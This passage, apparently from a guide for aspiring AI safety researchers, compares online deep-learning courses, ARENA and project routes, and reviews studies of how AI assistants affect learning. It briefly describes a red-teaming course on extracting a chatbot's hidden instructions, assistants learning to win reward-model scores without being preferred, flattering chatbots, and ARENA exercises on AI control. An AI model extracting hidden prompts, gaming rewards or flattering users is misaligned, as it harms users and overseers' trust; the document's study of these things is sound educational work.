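| 5% | 6% | 15% | Real transcripts differ from the training data |

The error on real transcripts is nearly the same in all three rows, but the remedies differ. Collecting more examples of the original kind would help with overfitting but not in the other two cases.

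The other method is error analysis. Suppose the classifier gets 15% of real transcripts wrong, and the researcher reads 100 of the mistakes and sorts them by hand. If 60 involve sarcasm and eight are in a language other than English, a perfect fix for sarcasm could cut the error to 6%, while one for other languages could only cut it to 13.8%. The analysis takes an afternoon and can prevent a month of work on the wrong problem. It also makes the researcher read the data, which people new to the field tend not to do enough.

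Along with these methods, Ng teaches the value of speed. *Error Analysis to your Rescue* (KDnuggets, 2018), a summary of the lessons, says he advises building a first system quickly and then iterating, particularly on problems that few others have worked on. Safety researchers give newcomers very similar advice about testing ideas fast and dropping the ones that are hard to implement.

The quizzes put the learner in charge of an imaginary project. A learner's notes on the course quote Ng's team promising "industry experience" that might otherwise take years to get, but that overstates what two quizzes can provide. The learner picks from options that somebody else thought of, while coming up with the options is much of the difficulty in research. Research data can also be ambiguous in ways a written scenario isn't.

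The course also assumes that the measure is right and the goal is to lower the number. A safety researcher often has to check that assumption. If the classifier flags half as many of a new chatbot's answers for agreeing with falsehoods, the chatbot may have become more honest, or it may phrase its agreement in a way the classifier misses. Ng's methods help here, because reading 100 transcripts would probably reveal the new phrasing, but checking the measure isn't one of the course's tasks.

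The beginner series covers this more briefly, in a week on evaluating and improving models in its second course, *Advanced Learning Algorithms*. The week has 17 videos and a graded programming assignment, so a learner who wants to compute these error rates as well as interpret them should do it too.

### The short courses

The short courses are closer to current work on language models than either specialization, but they require much less work. *Attention in Transformers* is typical, with 11 videos and three code examples that take an hour and 16 minutes in total. A finished notebook appears beside the video, and the learner can run it, edit it or ignore it. In many other short courses, the code sends requests to a company's model and prints the replies, so learners can build a working chatbot in an hour without seeing any of the model's internals. Some short courses now include quizzes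 or graded labs, but learners still mostly run code that someone else has written.

*Attention in Transformers* is one of the more useful courses for safety work. Josh Starmer, of the teaching company StatQuest, works through the matrix arithmetic for queries, keys and values, then codes attention in PyTorch, with and without the mask. The course answers most of the questions that learners in the forum thread still had. However, only about 17 minutes of video involve code, and the learner writes none of it unaided. Afterwards, someone could probably read an attention layer and explain each line, but writing a whole GPT-2, with its other layers, training loop and text generation, would still be a big step.

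Several courses cover post-training, the stage where developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If it scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training raises that probability when people did choose A. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Safety researchers study this process closely because an assistant can learn to produce answers that score highly but aren't what people prefer.

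DeepLearning.AI made its course *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with Google Cloud. Learners examine the two datasets, then fill in settings for a ready-made pipeline that tunes an open model, Llama 2, on Google's servers. They learn the order of the steps and what each one needs, but they don't write a reward model or the training loop, and knowing the pipeline itself is useful only to Google's customers. *Post-training of LLMs*, by Banghua Zhu of the University of Washington, is a better choice for research. It covers three methods on models small enough to study, including one that trains directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Learners still start with working code, but a researcher could reuse and change it.

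*Evaluating AI Agents*, made with Arize AI, teaches how to test systems that use tools and take several steps. The example agent answers questions about sales data. Learners record each step it takes, check some steps with ordinary code and have a language model grade others. The lessons use Phoenix, an open-source tool from Arize, which sells monitoring software. The main idea, that a tester should examine the agent's steps as well as its final answer, applies equally to an agent that might be doing something dangerous.

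A safety evaluator would also need some statistics. An agent that succeeds on 40 of 50 tasks has a success rate of 80%, plus or minus about 11 points, so another that succeeds on 44 may be no better. That uncertainty matters more when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release than when choosing between two versions of a product.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, made with the testing company Giskard, starts with attacks by hand, such as persuading a company's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, and then automates them with Giskard's open-source library. After the course, a learner could test a simple chatbot and write a script that tries many variations of an attack. The course covers attacks on applications, but red teams at AI developers and government institutes also test whether the model itself could help someone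 build a weapon or break into a network, which requires expert knowledge and much more careful measurement.

Many of the short courses are made with a company that teaches its own tool. The company has an incentive to present the problem as one its tool solves, but it also likely knows the tool better than anyone else, and the courses are short enough that the bias does little harm. The bigger problem is that the tools go out of date and are seldom the ones safety researchers use.

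### The skills that safety guides name

Current advice to aspiring research engineers is to learn PyTorch, write a small GPT-2 from scratch, and use Git to track changes to code. The suggested tool for evaluations is Inspect, an open-source framework from Britain's AI Security Institute. For interpretability it is TransformerLens, a PyTorch library for recording and changing the numbers inside a language model as it runs.

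| Skill | Nearest material in these courses | What is left to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a small GPT-2 | Transformer assignment; *Attention in Transformers*; PyTorch certificate | A decoder-only model, training it and generating text, without a template |
| Running evaluations with Inspect | *Structuring Machine Learning Projects*; *Evaluating AI Agents* | Inspect itself, writing good test questions, judging uncertainty |
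| Using TransformerLens | Logistic regression, residual networks, word vectors | Reading and editing a model's internals; forming a hypothesis about them |
| PyTorch | PyTorch certificate | Mostly practice |
| Git | Not a topic in either specialization | All of it |

These gaps differ in size. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a dataset of questions, a solver that gets answers from the model and a scorer that marks them. A competent Python programmer can get a simple one running in a day, and a learner from Ng's courses will recognise the structure because it's close to a test set and a measure of accuracy. TransformerLens is harder to use well because its commands only make sense to someone who knows what a query or a residual connection is, so the GPT-2 exercise usually comes first. For the same reason, a learner who understood the fifth course's transformer week has an advantage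 over one who copied it.

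## What changes when an AI assistant can complete the notebook?

The learners who copied the transformer assignment in 2021 at least had to find TensorFlow's tutorial and fit its code into the gaps. Someone taking the course now can paste the whole notebook into an AI assistant and get every missing function within a minute or two. Any automatically graded course has this problem, but Ng's notebooks are particularly easy for an assistant because the gaps are only a few lines long and the formulas and expected outputs are next to them. Even early code-generating models could solve most introductory programming exercises, according to *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how first-year students use AI.

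A passing score still shows that the code works, but it no longer shows that the learner wrote it or could write it again, so the certificate is worth less. Would-be researchers studying alone also lose their main way to check that they have understood the material, which was more useful to them than the certificate.

### What the platforms have done

Coursera says in its *Terms of Use* (2025) that it treats honour code violations "very seriously", but it's doubtful that such a rule achieves much. In the first pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment on AI and learning, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. These were paid crowd workers with no stake in the material, whereas most of Ng's learners have chosen to study it, but nobody watches Ng's learners either.

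Coursera also has its own chatbot for learners, called Coach. It published a post about Coach on 5 June 2024 and announced tools against cheating six days later. In *Coursera launches a new suite of Academic Integrity features*, Maggioncalda, then the chief executive, listed AI-assisted grading, proctoring, a browser that blocks other programs during a test, and viva exams, in which students explain work they have submitted.

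These tools are part of Coursera for Campus and are mainly for universities that want to give credit for online courses. The viva exam deals with written submissions, so it does little to stop students from using an AI assistant to fill a gap in a notebook. The newsletter On EdTech called the announcement vague. Coursera's *AI in higher education report 2026* credits the tools with supporting more than 13 million course completions, but that figure measures how widely universities use them, not how much cheating they prevent.

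DeepLearning.AI's image and sequence assignments last changed in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. An individual learner on either specialization therefore has to decide alone how much to use an AI assistant.

### Learning a new library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin's main experiment is the closest to what Ng's learners do. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week, more than half of whom had been programming for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each person read short explanations of the library and then had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks from starter code. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and would write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

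The people with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin give this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

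The gap was widest on debugging questions. The participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assisted participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
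| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Together, these averages give about 51% for the assisted group, which puts the unassisted group at roughly 67%. So the seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as people with no assistant. The 86% average is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

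The worst result is the most worrying for Ng's learners, because a notebook encourages the same habit. When a cell produces an error, the learner pastes the message into the assistant, tries the fix, and pastes in the next message. This is much like the Canadian students who changed something and relied on the autograder to check whether it had worked, except that the assistant also supplies the change.

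Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned participants to the two groups but not to the six patterns, so the people who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. They also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which is a poor way to study, and gave the quiz immediately afterwards. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the main finding went against the company's commercial interest.

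### Agents, tutors and the exam afterwards

The assistant in that experiment was a chat window running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with coding agents, which edit the files themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only syntax help, in snippets of five lines or fewer.

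The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Everyone then had to add three features using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code.

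Balepur and colleagues had also tested the students on web programming beforehand. The test predicted how well the chatbot group did on the first task but not how well the agent group did, because nearly everyone with an agent scored highly on it. An autograded course that allows agents has the same trouble telling strong programmers from weak ones. In both groups, students with better test scores still understood their code better.

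The students preferred the agent even though they felt they understood less. In the Harvard physics classes, students mistook an easy lecture for good learning, but these students seem to have noticed the loss of understanding and accepted it.

The best-known trial of AI assistants in education, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, involved younger learners. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes how 839 Turkish high school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that withheld direct answers, or with no AI, and then took an exam unaided. Both versions helped during practice. But students who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% worse on the exam than those who had practised without AI (*A Tutorial on Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI*, 2024). The second version's guardrails reduced this harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course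 RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes that this isn't evidence that students learned more with the guarded tutor than without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to produce text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to the assistant. The same review describes a set of trials with 1,222 people in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

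*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) cites an experiment in a massive online coding class, whose learners were the most like Ng's. Offering them a chatbot reduced engagement with the course but may have raised exam scores among those who used it. The 19-university trial found gains from AI that instructors had designed for their own courses, but someone studying alone has no instructor to do this.

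### Setting one's own guardrails

In most of these experiments, people who asked for explanations or hints retained more of what they learned than people who asked for answers. In *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026), explanations from the assistant were associated with better learning among programming students, and pasting in parts of the assignment was associated with worse learning. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, but it is consistent across quite different tasks and fits older research showing that worked examples help only people who study them.

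A learner can give an AI assistant the same rules that Balepur and colleagues gave their chatbot. The assistant would answer questions about syntax and concepts, never see or complete the assignment, and keep any code generic and no longer than five lines. No one has tested this on Ng's courses, and the learner can break the rules by opening another window.

Learners need to be most careful with an assistant when debugging. The learner mejiroalbon, whose cost grew until the program printed "nan", could today paste the function into an assistant and probably get a working one back. It would be better to ask for three possible causes of a growing cost and a quick test for each, without any code. The learner would then lower the learning rate, compare the slopes with a numerical estimate, and find the cause, which the forum thread never established.

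Assistants can also check a learner's explanations. Some researchers advise newcomers to describe a method in their own words, give the assistant a relevant paper, and ask what the description gets wrong. Chatbots tend to flatter, so it helps to say that somebody else wrote the description. An autograder can't give this kind of feedback, and an assistant gives it at no extra cost to the learner. However, a beginner won't always notice when the criticism is mistaken.

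### The case for getting to experiments sooner

Several safety advisers think engineering skill will become less important as AI gets better at writing code. If they are right, a beginner could take a short course such as *Attention in Transformers*, get an assistant to write the experiment, and learn the rest as needed. That would replace much of a series listed at 127 hours. One adviser describes a friend without a computer science degree who got into the MATS fellowship in 2023 because of good judgement about AI risk. The friend had GPT-4 write most of the experiment code and did very well.

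The productivity evidence also supports this view. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found that developers with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, wrote a small web server 55.8% faster than developers without it. Models have improved a lot since then and now do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten failures measurable on public benchmarks, such as deception. The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

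Even advisers who tell people to use language models throughout recommend writing a simple transformer from scratch early on. They also think knowing the fundamentals still helps people decide which experiments to run. They object to months of preparation, but would presumably accept a few weeks of writing code by hand.

### The case that judgement is now the scarce skill

The argument for the opposite conclusion is that Ng's notebooks leave learners little to do except write code. An AI assistant is very good at this, so a learner who uses one to fill in the gaps practises neither coding nor judgement.

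Models are worse at judging research than at writing code. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written. The researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

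*TASTE* has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The test therefore can't rank the models, and it barely separates the best one from guessing. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the test didn't give the judges enough resources to form a considered opinion. A different test, *TastyBench*, found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would collect citations, but it also questions whether citations measure good taste.

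Experienced researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering, and nothing in the test suggests that a beginner would do better than the model. Newcomers have a reason to start practising judgement early, because it takes years to acquire, but that doesn't mean they already have something to offer that an assistant lacks.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them on tasks such as planning research projects and graphic design, and the top models averaged 65% in October. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts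 and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, up from 65% for its predecessor a few weeks earlier, so anyone choosing what to study for the next two years can't count on models continuing to fall short of Epoch's standard.

### How much code to write by hand

Both sides have reason to value writing some code by hand. Researchers who let an agent write their experiments still have to notice when the result is wrong, and debugging was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Balepur and colleagues found that people who already knew how to program understood an agent's code better.

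A learner might ask an agent to train a probe that classifies statements as true or false on 200 examples, and get back clean code, a graph and 97% accuracy. If the agent split the statements at random, the same facts about Paris may be in both the training and test sets, and the 97% may only show that the probe memorised them. The learner can catch this without having written the code, but needs to ask how the agent split the data. Someone who has trained a classifier by hand and watched it overfit is more likely to ask.

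That is an argument for writing perhaps a dozen notebooks by hand, the ones whose content safety researchers use constantly, and using the assistant only for explanations. The argument is much weaker for the notebooks on face recognition or jazz improvisation, where a learner could reasonably let the assistant write the code, read it and move on. Writing code by hand also helps prepare for fellowship interviews, some of which still test coding without an assistant.

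An assistant is more useful in the exercises that Ng's courses leave out. If a beginner starts from an empty file to predict local house prices, an assistant might cut the work of collecting and cleaning sales records from a weekend to an hour. The beginner could spend the time saved choosing a baseline, deciding which sales to hold out for testing, and judging whether to trust the predictions.

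## Do the project-heavy alternatives prepare people better?

Most advisers who want newcomers to move on to projects are thinking of ARENA, replicating a paper, or the staged method that Nanda teaches for interpretability. All three assume some knowledge of machine learning, and ARENA's exercises look a lot like Ng's.

### Five weeks in London

ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and runs at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety organisations share. In the call for applicants for its ninth run, in October and November 2026, ARENA set out a week on each of five subjects:

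- deep learning fundamentals, which is optional and covers PyTorch, image networks, optimisers and backpropagation
- transformers and interpretability, in which participants build their own GPT-2 and then examine a model's internals
- reinforcement learning, ending with the methods that developers use on language models
- evaluations, in which participants write a benchmark, run it with Inspect and build agents
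- a final project, usually replicating a published paper

A normal day at ARENA starts with a lecture at ten, and participants then program in pairs until six, for around six hours excluding breaks. Partners work on the same code and take turns typing. If one gets stuck, the other often knows what to do, and if neither does, they can ask a teaching assistant. Each evening, participants fill in a short form that ARENA uses to match people who work well together.

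ARENA gives participants less help as the weeks go on, and it does this much more than Ng's courses do. The early exercises are the same for everyone. Later in the interpretability week, participants choose among several sets of exercises, and in the last week they choose a paper. But only one week in five is independent work, and a teaching assistant is still present then.

ARENA also updates its material much more often than DeepLearning.AI updates the two specializations. According to ARENA's own review, its second run had a unit on training at scale but none on evaluations. ARENA added a week on evaluations in September 2024 and exercises on probes and AI control in 2026.

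ARENA doesn't admit complete beginners and describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Applicants must code well in Python, know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and pass a coding test and an interview. Participants in its eighth run rated their knowledge of neural networks at 5.7 out of 10 on arrival, and 25 of the 27 who started still chose to attend the fundamentals week. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend, so many participants need savings or a cooperative employer.

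### A month of basics, then small projects

The September 2025 version of Nanda's method assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning. Learners then spend at most a month on the basics of interpretability. In that time they write a simple GPT-2 and learn a few core techniques well enough to code them, reading papers along the way but never for weeks at a time.

One of the early exercises makes a model more cheerful. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model and records the numbers in one of its middle layers. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

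steering vector = average for happy prompts − average for sad prompts

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector would be (2, −1). Adding it to an internal state of (0, 4) gives (2, 3). The learner adds the vector while the model writes, then has another model rate how happy the text seems.

The arithmetic is about as hard as in Ng's notebook on word vectors, which removes a direction instead of adding one. But here the learner has to choose the layer and the strength of the push, with no expected score to compare the result against. A higher rating could also mislead, because the text may have become gibberish full of exclamation marks, or a random vector of the same length may raise the rating just as much. No test will catch these problems, so the learner has to think to check for them.

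After the basics, the learner spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Nanda advises switching approaches after two hours without learning anything, and switching problems after two or three dead ends. Each project ends with at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. The learner then moves gradually to sprints of one to two weeks, choosing the questions more carefully and writing up the results.

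Nanda recommends this order because some skills get faster feedback than others. A coding mistake usually shows up within minutes, but it can take months to find out whether a question was worth asking. He therefore tells beginners to practise the skills with quick feedback first and to get a research question from a mentor or by extending a published paper until their own taste improves. This partly answers the worry that unguided struggle teaches novices little, because the learner has had a month of instruction by then and a bad idea wastes days instead of months.

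The method may not work as well elsewhere. Nanda thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because experiments are quick and need little computing power. Someone whose training runs take three days can't finish a project in a day. He also developed his advice while mentoring MATS fellows, who were selected competitively. Nobody has compared his method with any other.

### Rebuilding a published result

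In a replication, the learner takes the question, method and expected result from the paper and has to do everything else. The reproduction test in Google DeepMind's hiring advice allows "a few hundred hours", according to 80,000 Hours. ARENA's final week is about 30 hours, so its participants need a much smaller target, such as reproducing one central result.

ARENA's sample replication is a well-known interpretability paper on how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model should say "Mary". To find the parts responsible, the researcher also runs a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the answer should be "John". The researcher then copies the output of one part of the model from the first run into the second, and measures how far the answer moves back towards "Mary":

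share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Each term is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this is 3 for the original sentence, −3 for the corrupted one and 1.5 after copying. Copying then restores 4.5 of the 6-point difference, or 75%, so this part of the model carries much of the information.

The code for this is short, but it's easy to get wrong without noticing. If GPT-2 splits one of the names into two tokens, every later word shifts by one position, and the code copies numbers that belong to the wrong word. The program still runs and may report that almost nothing was restored, which looks like a discovery about the model. The paper may also leave out how many sentences it averaged over or how it chose the names.

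If the learner gets 40% where the paper reports 75%, the cause could be a bug, different sentences or a fragile result. The published number doesn't show which, whereas an autograder would at least identify the failing function. The learner can narrow it down by testing cases with known answers. Copying nothing should restore exactly 0%, and copying every part should restore 100%.

Learners can now easily skip the work of replicating a paper, because many papers come with code that an AI agent can download and run to reproduce the main graph. Learners who write the central method themselves, and open the published code only to compare, still do the difficult part. Replication gives no practice in choosing a question, though. ARENA suggests that participants then apply a paper's method to something new, which does give that practice.

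### What ARENA's results show

ARENA has published more about its outcomes than most programmes in the field. It asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 before and after the programme, and records their job plans on the last day.

| Run | Finished | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Safety jobs confirmed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 6, all from before the programme |
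| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | None reported; 4 people in hiring processes |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 8, mostly from before the programme |
| ARENA 4.0, September–October 2024 | 33 | No rating beforehand | No rating beforehand | No rating beforehand | 4 |

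In the four runs with both ratings, skill ratings rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Answers about specific tasks rose more. In the eighth run, confidence in building one kind of reinforcement learning agent went from 2.9 to 7.6, and confidence in building a simple one-layer transformer from scratch went from 6.6 to 9.2.

These are measures of confidence, though, and the Harvard physics students showed how badly people can judge their own learning. ARENA noticed a related problem in its sixth run. As they learned more, some participants realised they had rated themselves too high at the start, which made the measured gain too small. The eighth run had the most competitive selection yet, but its participants rated their starting PyTorch skill at 4.3, the lowest of the four runs. They were probably more modest or more aware of what they lacked, so a rating of 4 doesn't mean the same thing in every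 group.

ARENA also asks participants how long the same material would have taken them to learn alone. The eighth group estimated 9.6 weeks for the four taught weeks, though none of them had tried it. One participant wrote that the programme's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

The jobs are even harder to credit to the programme. All six people with confirmed posts after the eighth run had them before it started. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA attributes two of those to the programme. Of the 26, 12 had or were working towards a PhD, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA accepted about 6% of its 571 applicants, if it made 35 offers. It also gives the number as 30, but 35 fits better because eight people dropped out and 27 started. People who get through that selection would often have found work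 in the field anyway.

A fair test needs a comparison group. James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, says it has looked at applicants close to the cut-off and found that attending affected what they did next. ARENA hasn't published the analysis, and Hindmarch says the effect could come from having ARENA on a CV rather than from the teaching.

ARENA could partly answer this by choosing at random among borderline applicants. Suppose 15 got places and 15 didn't, and a year later 40% of the first group and 20% of the second had safety jobs. That 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 32 points. Repeating the lottery over eight runs would cut the margin to about 11 points, but would take nearly three years at three runs a year. For now, ARENA's figures show that capable people leave the programme more confident, but they provide little evidence about whether other training would have done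 as well.

### Should ARENA teach less?

In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a MATS research manager who has been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA argues that its exercises train the wrong skills. The exercises are small and self-contained, with a correct answer and ready-made tests, and people make nearly the same complaint about Ng's notebooks. Participants mostly use the training settings they are given because they don't have time to tune them, and they get little practice collecting or cleaning data. ARENA also gives more help than Ng does in one respect, since it supplies a full solution to every exercise.

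ARENA's exercises still have advantages. They use PyTorch, and a learner who finishes the transformer material has built a complete GPT-2. They also cover topics that safety researchers work on.

The proposal would replace the teaching with four one-week research sprints. The first three would cover interpretability, evaluations and fine-tuning, and participants would choose the fourth. An optional week beforehand would teach practical matters such as renting computing power, working with coding agents and managing a project. Applicants would learn the notebook material on their own and pass an automated test on it. MATS fellows would mentor participants.

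The research manager also thinks ARENA works mainly as a signal to other programmes, because many participants have done safety research before they arrive, and at least four graduates of ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, went on to elite fellowships. This is weak evidence, because four successes mean little without the number of people who tried, and, as Hindmarch replied, ARBOx may have helped them. The research manager then conceded that "signalling" might be the wrong word, and argued instead that these programmes all select similar people, who were likely to do well with or without ARENA.

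Hindmarch agreed that sprints would probably teach more than ARENA if everyone had mastered the notebooks first. But people generally struggle to get through the notebooks alone, so he expected few to be ready. Another commenter calculated that someone doing one notebook every two weeks would need most of a year to finish. The research manager replied that a few notebooks contain most of the value, and described skimming some well enough to help participants working through them.

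A third commenter expected people to arrive rusty and to need very specific projects of 20 to 30 hours, with concrete goals and built-in help. If that is right, each sprint would look much like ARENA's existing final week.

The most useful reply came from sturb, a former participant who has since completed MATS. Sturb thought the most valuable material would fit into a week and that solving set problems had done little to improve their own research. For sturb, the lasting benefits were confidence, the validation of getting in, and the people. Sturb still thought most people in AI safety would be much better off doing ARENA. An ARBOx organiser also stressed confidence and motivation, but reported that participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had developed their technical skills.

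Nobody in this exchange has measured whether sprints or notebooks produce better researchers. The expertise reversal effect suggests that the answer depends on the learner. The case for sprints is strong for the eight people in the latest run who came from safety jobs or fellowships, but much weaker for someone who has never written a training loop. MATS makes a similar distinction in its advice to applicants, listing bootcamps such as ARENA for developing technical skills and self-directed projects for gaining research experience.

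Participants may not want less help, either. On the eighth run, some complained that the evaluations exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track, and only one of the 26 chose the evaluations week as a favourite. Some also wanted clearer guidance on baselines and statistical significance. Even people with PhDs find it uncomfortable to work without an answer key, but that week was probably more like research than the weeks they preferred.

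### Working through it alone

ARENA runs a Slack group for people working through its free exercises on their own, but it wrote them for pairs with a teaching assistant nearby. Someone working alone gets stuck more often and for longer, and may not manage six hours of concentration without a partner to share the typing.

People who have done the programme in London advise solo learners to skip much of the material. Even before the 2026 additions, the interpretability chapter had about nine days of material for a five-day week, so the London participants never finish it either. One suggested selection keeps the days on image networks and on building a transformer, treats coding backpropagation by hand as optional, and skips the day on ray tracing, which teaches array manipulation at greater length than most people need. A learner who gets stuck can look up the one missing piece in the solution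 and then close it.

The same advice includes a simple test. The learner does enough of the preparatory exercises to move on, then the image networks day and the transformer day, and notes how long each takes. Anyone who gets through all three can probably handle the rest. Those who get through them very slowly, at one day's material a week, could need half a year for the full programme, which is a long time to put off a first project.

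Part-time group programmes are a compromise. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes one, the 14-week Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), for people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family to go abroad. TARA keeps the fixed schedule that ARENA's participants valued highly.

### Two routes in hours

Suppose a learner knows Python and some linear algebra but no machine learning, and wants to prepare for a first small project on a language model. They could take the whole Deep Learning Specialization first, or start with a small GPT-2 and learn only what they need to work with it.

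| Step | Specialization first | GPT-2 first | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning Specialization | 127 | – | DeepLearning.AI's listed length |
| Introductory videos on neural networks | – | 10 | A guess |
| ARENA's preparatory exercises | 19 | 19 | ARENA's 8 hours, times 2.4 |
| Image networks and training loops in PyTorch | – | 16 | One ARENA day of 6.5 hours, times 2.4 |
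| Building GPT-2 | 16 | 32 | The same, doubled for the learner with less background |
| Total hours | 162 | 77 | |

The factor of 2.4 comes from an estimate by ARENA's eighth group that four weeks of teaching would take 9.6 weeks to learn alone. Those participants had passed a hard selection, so a typical beginner may well be slower. Except for the length of the specialization, all the figures are guesses or estimates by ARENA's participants, and learners' own times vary widely around that length.

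Starting with GPT-2 saves about 85 hours, or eight to nine weeks at ten hours a week. That is enough time for four three-day projects. Doubling every figure in that column would bring the total to 154 hours, still slightly less than the other route. The learner would miss recurrent networks, most of the material on images, and Ng's lessons on error analysis, although the lessons are short and easy to add.

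Comparing the routes by hours ignores the chance of giving up, which is probably higher on the shorter one. Learners in the specialization can earn a passing score every few days, while someone building GPT-2 alone may spend a whole weekend unable to work out why the model produces nonsense. But that person would find out within two or three weeks if the project was too hard, and could still take the first of Ng's deep learning courses before trying again.

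## Does a certificate help someone get into a safety fellowship or job?

Most people who start a large online course never earn its certificate. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) analysed 12.67 million registrations for courses that Harvard and MIT ran on edX, a rival of Coursera, up to May 2018. About half of the people who registered never opened the course. Completion rates among the rest depended heavily on who was counted, as these figures for 2017–18 show.

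| Group (the groups overlap) | Learners | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened the course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3.1% |
| Those who said in a survey that they meant to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for the certificate track | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46.0% |

Paying probably explains only part of the difference in completion rates. People who pay have usually decided to finish, and some may wait to pay until they are confident they will. Over five years, paying learners' completion rate stayed between 44% and 56%, with no lasting improvement.

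These figures are old and come from another platform. Coursera now makes people pay after the first module, so its paying learners probably include more who are half committed. The figures also describe single courses. If 46% of people finished each course, regardless of whether they had finished the earlier ones, about 2% would finish all five in the Deep Learning Specialization. The real rate must be higher, because someone who finishes one course is more likely to finish the next, but it is probably well below 46%.

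### Certificates in the ordinary job market

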